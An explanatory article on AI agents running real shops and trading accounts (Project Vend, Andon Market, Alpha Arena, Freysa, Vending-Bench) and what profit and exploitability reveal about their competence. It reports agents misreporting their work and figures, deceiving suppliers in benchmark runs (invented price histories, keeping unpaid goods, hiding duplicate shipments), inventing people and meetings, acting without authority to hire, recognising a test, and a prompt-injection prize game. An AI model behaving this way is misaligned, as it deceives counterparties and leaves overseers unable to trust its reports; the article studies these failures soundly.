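# Real-money deployments of AI agents as tests of strategic ability

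## What makes an agent deployment real

For about a month in early 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, let Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model decided what to stock and what to charge, and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the office chat system. Its instructions, quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with the warning that a balance below zero meant bankruptcy.

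Project Vend is one of a series of trials, the earliest from late 2024, in which companies and research groups have given AI systems a shop, a trading account, a fundraising goal or cryptocurrency. The systems deal with people and trade in markets where others can profit from their mistakes. The organisers want to learn how competent the systems are and how easily others can take advantage of them. Most of the sums are small, and in most cases the organisation that ran the trial also published the results.

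These deployments test a *language-model agent*, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can take actions such as sending messages, setting prices or placing orders. The *scaffold* is everything around the model that shapes its actions, including prompts, tools, memory, checks and any other agents. In the office shop, it included a web search tool, control over the checkout prices, and a notebook. The agent needed the notebook because the shop's full history would have exceeded the amount of text the model can process at once. A *counterparty* is the person, firm or program on the other side of a deal, with interests of its own.

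Alpha Arena, a trading contest that the start-up Nof1 launched in October 2025, has one of the simplest loops. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, software calls the model every two to three minutes with fixed instructions and current prices and account data. The model returns a coin, a direction, a quantity and a level of borrowing, along with a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an exit plan. The software turns that answer into an order on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The model does nothing between calls and doesn't carry a long conversation from one call to the next.

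### Four senses of "real"

People who call an agent deployment real may mean that the assets have value, that the counterparties have their own interests, that someone bears the consequences, or that nobody can easily undo what the agent has done. Deployments often have some of these features without the others.

For this purpose, an asset has value if people outside the trial would pay for it. DX Terminal Pro, a 2026 event, meets that test because members of the public funded its trading agents with ether (ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network). *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version had 36,651 agents and 2.07 million trades, but does not count it as evidence of reliable trading because its currency was worth nothing. A single experiment can also contain both kinds of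 asset. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained over the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel copies of one market. Anthropic honoured the deals from only one copy, and the participants did not learn which until they had filled in a survey.

Deployments also differ in whether the other parties have real interests of their own. The customers in the office shop wanted cheap goods, and some wanted to see the agent misbehave. But Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not send real emails. The shop's results are therefore better evidence of how the agent handled customers than of how it would fare against a vendor trying to overcharge it.

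A *stake* is what someone gains or loses by the outcome. In these trials, the stake usually belongs to the organiser, a user or a bystander. Whether the agent itself can have a stake is a separate problem. Users put their own ETH into DX Terminal Pro and bore the losses. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs handed to an agent named Luna in April 2026, some of the consequences fall on staff. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee for repeated lateness. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the formal employer and guarantees the workers' pay, which reduces the harm to staff but does not remove it.

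Actions in a real deployment are also harder to undo than actions in a simulation. A programmer can rerun a simulation from the same starting point many times, but nobody can rerun a settled blockchain trade or a dismissal. Some actions can be partly reversed, as when an employer rehires a worker or a shop refunds a customer, and organisers often limit irreversibility on purpose. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on prediction markets, which are exchanges where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The organisers barred each agent from putting more than 15% of its account into any one market, because an agent that lost everything on a single bet would have had nothing left to trade with for the rest of the study.

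### From simulation to ordinary business

A simulation normally has none of the four features. Project Vend grew out of a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model runs an imaginary vending machine business. Human players can bring real motives into a simulation, as about 3,500 people did in the predecessor of DX Terminal Pro, but the money is still imaginary and the organisers can reset the simulation.

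*Paper trading*, or trading at live market prices with simulated money, is a step closer to a real deployment. The prices come from people with money at stake, but none of them trades with the agent. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models this way for 50 days on US stocks and on Polymarket, a prediction market. Its simulation fills every order at the displayed price, at no cost. An agent that holds quantities *q* when prices move to *p* has a portfolio worth *v* = *q*·*p*. It picks the share *a* of that value to hold in each asset, and the program gives it *va*/*p* units of each. Since the shares add up to one, the new portfolio is still worth exactly *v*.

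Simulated trading makes an agent look better than it would on a real exchange, by an amount that is hard to work out afterwards. Zhang and colleagues ran some models with real money and others in simulation. They note that the exchange often rejected real orders because nobody would take the other side at the agent's price, while simulated orders always went through. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), the simulated accounts also had no slippage, which is the gap between the price a trader sees and the price it gets, and paid none of the funding charges that pass between holders of opposing positions. The program closed failing leveraged positions (those built on borrowed money) about twice as late as the real exchange would have.

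A live deployment with capped money has all four features in reduced form. It usually has a *bounded stake*, meaning that the largest possible loss is fixed in advance. In Prediction Arena, each agent had its own $10,000 account on the exchange Kalshi, with no borrowing, transfers or overdrafts. In DX Terminal Pro, users could lose at most what they had deposited, and the agent could swap tokens but not withdraw funds.

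Ordinary commercial use is the most realistic kind of deployment, because no researcher has set the limits or chosen the end date. Barton and colleagues describe agents as routinely holding and moving real money in public markets by mid-2026, and *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) counts more than 17,000 agents launched on a single platform, Virtuals Protocol, by September 2025. Launch counts somewhat overstate how many agents handle money. On ElizaOS, another popular framework in the same study, trading is an optional add-on, so not every agent built with it can do so. Commercial use also gives researchers less control, because thousands of users give different instructions to different models at different times, which makes it very hard to tell what caused any one result. DX Terminal Pro was a compromise, as its users risked their own money while the operators kept the model and the prompt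 template fixed for all 21 days.

### What counts as strategic ability

*Strategic ability* is the ability to act well when the outcome depends on how others respond. Some of the contracts in Prediction Arena concerned the weather, which does not react to bets, but each trade still needed a seller, who might have had a better forecast than the buyer. Traders call this problem adverse selection. The offers open to a poorly informed buyer tend to be the ones better-informed sellers are glad to make.

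How much other participants respond to the agent varies a lot between deployments. A customer in a chat channel can read the agent's last message and try another line of attack. In DX Terminal Pro, every agent traded the same 12 tokens, so one agent's purchase changed the price for the next. In Prediction Arena, the agents' positions were deliberately too small to move prices, and other traders had no particular reason to adapt to them. A shop with a few hundred dollars may therefore be a harder test of strategic ability than a trading account many times its size.

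Strategic ability also depends on *exploitability*, or how much a counterparty can gain at an agent's expense by seeking out its weaknesses. Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, tested almost nothing else. The agent had access to a prize pool, and anyone could pay to send it a message and try to persuade it to hand over the money. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, calls the game in effect a prompt injection challenge with money attached. Prompt injection is the use of crafted text to override a model's instructions. Each message cost more than the last, up to $444.36, and players could inspect the agent's prompt and source code before they paid.

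### Why researchers left the laboratory

The usual way to test a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Nof1 argues that static tests soon end up in the text that companies use to train their next models, which can then score well from memory. This problem is called *contamination*. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) points to a reason why keeping the questions secret is a poor defence: the leading models run on their makers' computers, so anyone who wants to test one has to send its maker the questions. A market avoids contamination because tomorrow's prices are not yet in anybody's training data.

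Analysts normally check a trading strategy by running it on historical prices, which is called backtesting. This method breaks down with language models. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, for example, has already been trained on accounts of that month's market crash, as a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor in May 2026 explains. This problem is called *look-ahead bias*. Removing dates and company names from the data may reduce it, but a model can still recognise a famous crash from the shape of the prices.

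Both arguments support using live data, but neither requires real money. LiveTradeBench avoids contamination and look-ahead bias with paper trading. The argument for real money is that it brings real counterparties. Nof1 chose real capital because paper trading cannot reproduce adverse selection or the difficulty of getting orders filled. In a shop, real customers can also do things that a simulation's designers didn't anticipate. Simulated customers do what their designers wrote or, if a language model plays them, prompted. A designer would probably not have written the Anthropic employee who jokingly asked the office shop for a tungsten cube, or the colleagues who then wanted their own.

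Real bargaining also needs goods that people care about. Anthropic presents Project Deal partly as a response to earlier research on agent negotiation, which mostly used hypothetical items. Participants who must take home whatever their agent buys have a reason to state their preferences honestly beforehand.

### The main deployments

Eight deployments supply most of the evidence. They differ in what the organisers put at risk, and one, the AI Village, involved hardly any risk. In this project, which grew from a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, four agents with their own computers tried to raise money for a charity they had picked. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* covers the first 30 days. The money came from donors, so if the agents did poorly, the charity would receive less but nobody would lose capital. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* explains that the organisers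 closed the group chat to humans when they repeated the fundraiser in 2026. This removed a source of both help and mischief.

The dates for Freysa end with The Block's report, *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). The dates for Alpha Arena's first season come from AI World, and the terms for Andon Market come from KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

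| Deployment | Operator | Date | Duration | Money at risk, and whose | Counterparties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | Freysa's developers | 22 to 29 November 2024 | About a week | Prize pool of about $45,000 to $47,000; players' message fees | 195 paying players |
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Early 2025 | About a month | The organisers' starting balance and stock | Anthropic employees; Andon Labs posing as wholesaler |
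| AI Village, first season | AI Digest | 2025 | 30 days, about two hours a day | Donors' gifts to a charity | The public |
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Nof1 | 18 October to 3 November 2025 | 17 days | $10,000 of the operator's money for each of six models | Traders on Hyperliquid |
| Project Deal | Anthropic | December 2025 | One week | $100 from Anthropic for each of 69 employees, plus their belongings | Other employees' agents |
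| Prediction Arena | Arcada Labs | 12 January to 9 March 2026 | 57 days | $10,000 of the operator's money on Kalshi for each of six models; further accounts on Polymarket | Traders on both exchanges |
| DX Terminal Pro | DX Research Group | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 21 days | 4,984 ETH from users, across 3,505 accounts | Other users' agents |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | From April 2026 | Still open in August 2026 | $100,000 and a three-year lease, from Andon Labs | Shoppers, suppliers, job applicants and staff |

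Alpha Arena also ran four later contests on US technology stocks, with eight models, two weeks and $10,000 per model each time.

### Two kinds of validity

A score from any of these deployments can mislead if it lacks *construct validity*, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is taken to measure. For example, an agent that buys whatever is on offer and never sells will finish with a profit if prices happen to rise for two weeks, but that profit will reflect the market rather than the agent's strategic ability.

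*External validity* is whether a result found in one setting holds in another. LMArena ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Its rankings may measure those preferences fairly, but Yu and colleagues found that a high rank did not imply good results in trading.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition or belief that it is being tested, threatens external validity because a model that behaves well under observation may behave differently when it believes the stakes are real. Real customers and real money probably make a test harder to recognise, but not impossible. Anthropic told its shopkeeping agent that it was emailing people when the messages went through the chat program Slack, and the agent found out.

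## Profit as a measure of competence in agent-run shops

Profit is an attractive way to score an agent running a real shop because it depends on customers choosing to spend their own money, and the organisers don't need judges to assess the agent. But a shop can also make or lose money for reasons that have little to do with its manager. The businesses Andon Labs has set up since 2025 give some idea of how poorly profit can reflect competence.

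### The first month in the office

The shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the organisers nicknamed Claudius, received written instructions that included a starting balance, the addresses of the machine and its stockroom, and a warning not to order far more than would fit. The machine held about 10 items per slot, and storage held about 30 of each product. Andon Labs staff would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. The organisers also told Claudius that it could sell more than ordinary office snacks.

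A special order usually began with a Slack message from an employee. The agent searched the web for a supplier, quoted a price and emailed its supposed wholesaler. Andon Labs staff then brought the goods to the office.

Sonnet 3.7 did some parts of running the shop well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. When another suggested pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a service to take them. It also turned down orders for sensitive goods.

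Its commercial judgement was much worse. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind, though a six-pack costs $15 online in the US. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and so sold some of them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. It raised a price in response to demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free. Customers also talked it into discounts and giveaways.

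The agent did not reliably learn from these mistakes. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up nearly all of its customers. The agent agreed, announced a plan to scrap discount codes, and was offering them again within days.

The shop lost money over the month. Its value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. The Irn-Bru episode is probably better evidence of incompetence than the overall loss. If the customer meant the offer, the agent passed up about $85 before delivery costs, and nothing about the shop or its customers forced it to. The overall loss combines errors of that kind with the effects of a craze for tungsten that few ordinary shops would face.

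Some failures hardly show up in a profit figure. On 31 March 2025 the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon The Simpsons.

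The next morning the agent told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent sent a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place, and wrote that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or why it ended. The episode may have cost the shop very little, but few owners would trust a manager who had behaved this way with a larger business.

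Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business. The company attributed many of the errors to missing tools and loose instructions, and speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests. If that diagnosis was right, better tools and stricter instructions should have improved the results.

### New models, cost records and a chief executive

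Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced Sonnet 3.7, and the business had grown to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. The inventory system now always showed what the agent had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. The agent also had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting money before it placed an order. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a human checked every purchase.

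One of the most effective changes was to require the agent, through new prompts, to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. In the first phase it had tended to answer requests straight away with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, prices went up and waits got longer, but the agent could usually keep to what it had quoted.

The organisers also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set the shopkeeper targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and the shopkeeper had to report back to it. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

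The chief executive was less strict than those figures suggest. It refused more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these loses the full price of an item, while a discount loses only part of it. Anthropic itself suggests that the shop may have started making money in spite of the chief executive.

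The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence", until the organisers tightened the prompts. In one message that Anthropic published, the chief executive reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and understated the remaining gap by about $64, giving it as $12,287.25.

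A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, did better. Many of its products made a decent profit, and its most popular one was a branded stress ball. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, and doing so became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser-etching machine to put logos on them. Anthropic thinks this agent helped partly because its job was clearly separate from that of the shopkeeper, which could then concentrate on food and drink.

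By the end of the second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, although Anthropic still joked about the international expansion of a business that could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items. It is hard to credit the newer models with the improvement, because the tools, the instructions and the number of agents changed over the same months, and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

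Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. They had taken a little over $14,000 from more than 500 users, or roughly $2,000 per machine. Andon Labs had tried six models, but none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, "despite regular intervention" by its staff.

### What the simulation scores

The simulation behind Project Vend has continued alongside the real shops. The original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether a model could run a business coherently over a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It then looked for a support team that didn't exist, sent emails announcing that the business had closed, and later sent another protesting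 "unauthorized fees".

Much as in the blazer episode, the agent in the simulation got a fact about its suppliers wrong and then sent increasingly urgent messages to people who could not help. The simulation therefore gave some warning of how a real shop might go wrong, even though it had no real customers.

The current version gives each model $500 and one simulated year. The model's score is its bank balance at the end, so unsold stock doesn't count. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version added dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, partly because of what had happened in real deployments. In a separate arena version, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers.

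The scores below are from September 2026 and come from two Andon Labs sources, the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The single-player scores are averages of five or six runs.

| Model | Balance after a year alone | Average balance over four arena games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Did not take part |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
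| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Did not take part |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Did not take part |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Did not take part |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | Did not take part |

Small differences in this table mean little. Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, far more than the model's $245 lead over Opus 4.7. The larger gaps are more informative. GPT-6 Sol was well ahead of its two arena opponents both in the arena and in the single-player runs.

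Whether these scores are good depends on the baseline. IntuitionLabs gives the human baseline for the first version of the benchmark as $844, which several models beat by thousands of dollars. For the second version, Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result. The two versions have different rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The $63,000 estimate also assumes good play, and an ordinary person might make much less.

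The benchmark *AutoVend* (October 2026) simulates a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple program that managed the stock by fixed rules. An agent can make a profit and still be a poor choice of manager if a cheap program would have earned more.

Scoring by final balance also rewards some behaviour that a real business could not get away with for long. In the September 2026 runs, all three new models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier could stop delivering or sue, so part of the simulated profit may be money that a real shop would have to give back.

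A low score can also mislead. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th after recognising the simulation as a test and placing orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

The real shop exposed gaps in the agents' knowledge that a bank balance would probably never have revealed. An Anthropic engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shopkeeper and chief executive agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was well below California's minimum. A simulation can include situations like these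 only if its designers think of them.

### A shop and a café open to the public

Running Andon Market was much harder than running the office fridge. Its agent, Luna, had to choose the stock for an empty shop in a wealthy part of San Francisco, recruit staff, and attract customers who had no connection to an AI company. SFist (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that its main instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna had the shop ready by opening day but failed to schedule any staff.

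According to NBC News, people at Andon Labs opened Luna's bank and email accounts, gave it a list of priorities before the launch, and continued to approve significant purchases. Within those limits, Luna researched the neighbourhood, decided what to sell and haggled with suppliers. Early on, it forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely.

Most reporters who visited that spring thought the stock was odd. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story, describes empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes the place more favorably, as feeling much like any small gift shop, although the selection seemed off. Luna had spent about $13,000 on running the store by then.

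The most recent figures for the shop date from September 2026. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. The shop had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, and sales were far below the cost of the model's tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. Customers who wanted a bottle of soda had to order it from Luna by telephone, because the clerk at the counter was not allowed to sell it.

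Luna's record as a manager of people is mixed. Stan reports that the worker Luna dismissed in August had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. An employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had. A clerk interviewed by IEEE Spectrum called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. But he also said that he sometimes ignored its instructions and that it was almost as if he ran the store himself while an AI kept a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

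Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a capable start, in which Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor tables and opened accounts with wholesalers.

Mona was worse at the daily ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of 120 eggs that arrived at a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the repeated orders to the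 limited amount of text the model can process at once. When an old order drops out of that text, the agent has no record of placing it.

By 12 May the café had taken $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs hoped that much of the spending was the one-off cost of setting up, but later figures make that explanation less convincing. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. It had averaged about $200 a day in its first month, and fewer than 10 purchases of coffee and sandwiches are unlikely to add up to that much. Sales have therefore probably fallen since the opening, perhaps because the first customers came out of curiosity.

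### Petersson's claim

In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, who co-founded and runs Andon Labs, gave a far more favourable assessment of the vending machine in Anthropic's office a year on. "I don't actually think humans can do much better," he said in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said it had already been doing so well six months earlier that it had become a bit boring.

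The losses in San Francisco and Stockholm don't refute this, because Petersson was talking about the vending machine, and he described the café and the store as messier businesses. He estimated that full replacement of human management was zero years away for a vending machine company, about two for something like Walmart and about five for health care.

Even so, the evidence for the claim is thin. Petersson gave no sales or profit figures with it. The December 2025 results fit the first half of his account, since the machine had mostly stopped losing money by then, but they don't include a human manager for comparison. His own company's $63,000 estimate suggests that a skilled person could do far better than any current model, at least in the simulated version of the business. Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the claim. By September 2026 it had opened a waiting list for Pion,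 a platform where other people can hand their businesses over to its agents.

Andon Labs also asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for the conference where Petersson spoke. About 25 Fortune journalists sent it requests and tried to trip it up. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made a similar mistake in the simulation more than a year earlier. Petersson acknowledged that the agent does well with a single task but struggles with a hundred at once.

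His statement could also be true for a less impressive reason. An office fridge can sell only so much, so once an agent buys sensibly and charges more than it pays, even an excellent manager may have little to add. If so, the vending machine has become too easy a test to distinguish a competent manager from a brilliant one. A good manager can probably make more of a difference at Andon Market, because someone has to work out what the neighbourhood wants to buy.

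Petersson also says that these businesses have no human decision-makers. Luna's post for Andon Market, *On Running a Real Business*, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and takes problems such as broken tools or uncertainty about strategy to its "Board". But an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and NBC News found that Andon Labs still approved the significant purchases. People who can veto every large order can prevent the worst mistakes even if they make no routine decisions.

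### From profit to competence

The office shops had advantages that most businesses lack. Their customers worked a few steps away, many of them for the company whose model ran the shop, and bought things partly for the fun of dealing with an AI. They also gave the agent useful ideas, including the pre-order service. But some of them spent months trying to get things for free, and the first machine stood next to a fridge of free drinks. It is hard to say whether the setting raised or lowered profits overall, so it is also hard to infer from the first phase's losses or the second phase's gains how an agent would do with an ordinary vending machine.

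The shops also depended on work that may not have appeared in their accounts. Andon Labs charged the agents a fee for physical tasks such as restocking, but its staff also read almost every customer conversation, handled refunds by hand and reviewed outgoing emails. Anthropic said in its second-phase results that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, some of it to get them out of trouble with customers.

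Help from customers and the operator can affect a shop's profit more than months of ordinary trading. In one of the seven office deployments, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a happy hour and priced everything at $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck. By the agent's own estimate, the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 in revenue. After a customer raised doubts about the plan, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Because the customers were patient and Andon Labs was attentive, the shop's accounts are weak evidence of how much the agent would have cost a business without their help.

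Some costs may be missing from the books. Anthropic does not say whether the profit on engraved tungsten cubes accounts for the cost of the laser-etching machine. Andon Market's lead attendant told Axios that the store's backers would cover rent and operations for three years. The $40,000 fall in Luna's budget, to $60,000, may therefore be less than the shop's actual losses.

The model's running costs also make a large difference to profit. According to Tuutti, the café's token costs match or exceed its revenue on many days. On those days it could not make a profit even if the coffee, premises and baristas were free. Fewer than 10 purchases a day wouldn't pay a human manager's salary either, so the café may have too few customers to support any manager, human or AI.

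Losses are therefore as hard to interpret as profits. SFist reports that Andon Labs' founders never expected the San Francisco shop to make much money, and the shop's lead attendant told Axios that the staff weren't pushing sales. New shops often lose money at first, and a clerk who may not sell a bottle of soda would make any manager's job harder. Some of Luna's losses may come from how Andon Labs set up the experiment. The duplicate orders and the forgotten attendance policy are better evidence against the agents, because they would be mistakes in any shop.

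One way to reduce these problems is to let agents choose their own businesses and sell to strangers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* does this in a contest where AI systems devise businesses and compete to make the most real profit. In December 2026, eight of the businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a translation service, had made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142. They were new, and a few weeks of losses are normal for a start-up. Because the contest doesn't rely on curious office employees as customers, any profit will be more convincing than the vending machine's.

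Profit would still not show whether a person could have done better with the same money. That requires comparing the agent with a human manager, or a simple program like the one in *AutoVend*, under the same conditions, and none of these shops had such a comparison. Anthropic's machines in three cities would have suited one fairly well. The organisers could have rotated a human, a fixed set of rules and the agent through each site every few weeks, with the same budget, suppliers and help from staff, and deducted each one's full cost from its profit.

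## Exploitability by customers and paid challengers

The accounts of an agent-run shop record what customers took from it, but not what a more determined customer could have taken. For simple games, game theory precisely defines the most an opponent could take. That definition doesn't carry over to a shop, but it helps explain why a month without incidents proves so little about how much the shop could lose.

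### The most an opponent could win

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. The *value* of the game is what the opponent wins on average when both sides play as well as possible. The exploitability of a player's strategy is how much more than the value an opponent could win by choosing the best reply to it. Write *u*(*s*, *t*) for the opponent's average winnings when the player uses strategy *s* and the opponent uses *t*, and *v* for the value. Then:

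exploitability of *s* = (the largest *u*(*s*, *t*) over all possible *t*) − *v*

In rock-paper-scissors at $1 a round, either player can break even on average by choosing among the three moves with equal odds, so the game's value is zero. If one player instead picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 25 cents a round. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose 25 cents. The opponent can't do better by mixing moves, so the first player's exploitability is 25 cents a round.

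An opponent who had not noticed the habit might play rock for a hundred rounds, roughly break even, and conclude that the player had no weakness. Luck aside, any one opponent's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. Finding the exact figure requires checking every possible reply, which is easy with only three moves.

Nobody can do that for a shop, because a customer's possible moves include every message a person could write and every document a person could forge. The agent also changes whenever the organisers replace its model or rewrite its instructions. And trade isn't zero-sum. If a customer pays $3 for a drink that cost the shop $1 and is worth $4 to the customer, both gain, so there is no single value from which to measure the excess.

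A shopkeeper also gives up more to avoid being exploited than a rock-paper-scissors player, who can become unexploitable at no loss by randomising evenly. Refusing every unusual request would make the shopkeeper hard to trick, but would also mean turning away good business such as the $100 offer for Irn-Bru.

An exploit therefore gives only a lower bound on how much customers could take from an agent. If a customer persuades the agent to give away a $100 item, customers could take at least $100 from that version of the agent, under the checks in place at the time. If nobody finds an exploit, the lower bound is zero, which is true of even the most gullible agent. Language models' answers also vary by chance, so a trick that worked once might work only one time in fifty, and most of the episodes below happened once.

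### Anthropic's employees

In the first phase of Project Vend, in early 2025, customers won concessions from Claude Sonnet 3.7 simply by asking. According to Anthropic, the agent gave out numerous discount codes over Slack and let many other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It refused when customers tried to get instructions for making harmful substances, so it could turn them down, but it rarely did so to protect its profits.

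By the second phase, the shopkeeper agent ran on newer models and was much better at ordinary sales, but it was still easy to mislead. When staff voted on a name for the new chief executive agent, an employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for this name, and the shopkeeper accepted the claim without evidence. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and the shopkeeper announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. Anthropic had to step in and give the job to Seymour Cash, the agent it had already chosen.

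The false election was potentially more serious than a free tungsten cube, even though it may have cost the shop nothing. The chief executive decided on discounts and refunds, so a dishonest person in that position might have been able to approve their own. A measure of exploitability based only on lost money would not include this risk.

The onion contract's larger risk was legal, and it could have hurt the shop without enriching anyone, whichever way the price of onions moved. The contract also exposed the shop to a rise in that price. Under the terms that the chief executive agent drafted, the engineer would buy the onions at the January market price. If that was above $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop. The agent had chosen $0.65 as the middle of the range of supplier prices it found, $0.50 to $0.80. At $0.80,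 the shop would have owed $60 on the 400 pounds. The shop charged no fee for taking this risk, and the engineer might have known more about onions.

Some employees also tried to buy gold bars below the market price to profit from the difference. Anthropic does not report that any succeeded. Of all the schemes, this one is closest to a zero-sum game. Gold has a public price and is easy to resell, so the shop's loss would have nearly equaled the buyer's gain.

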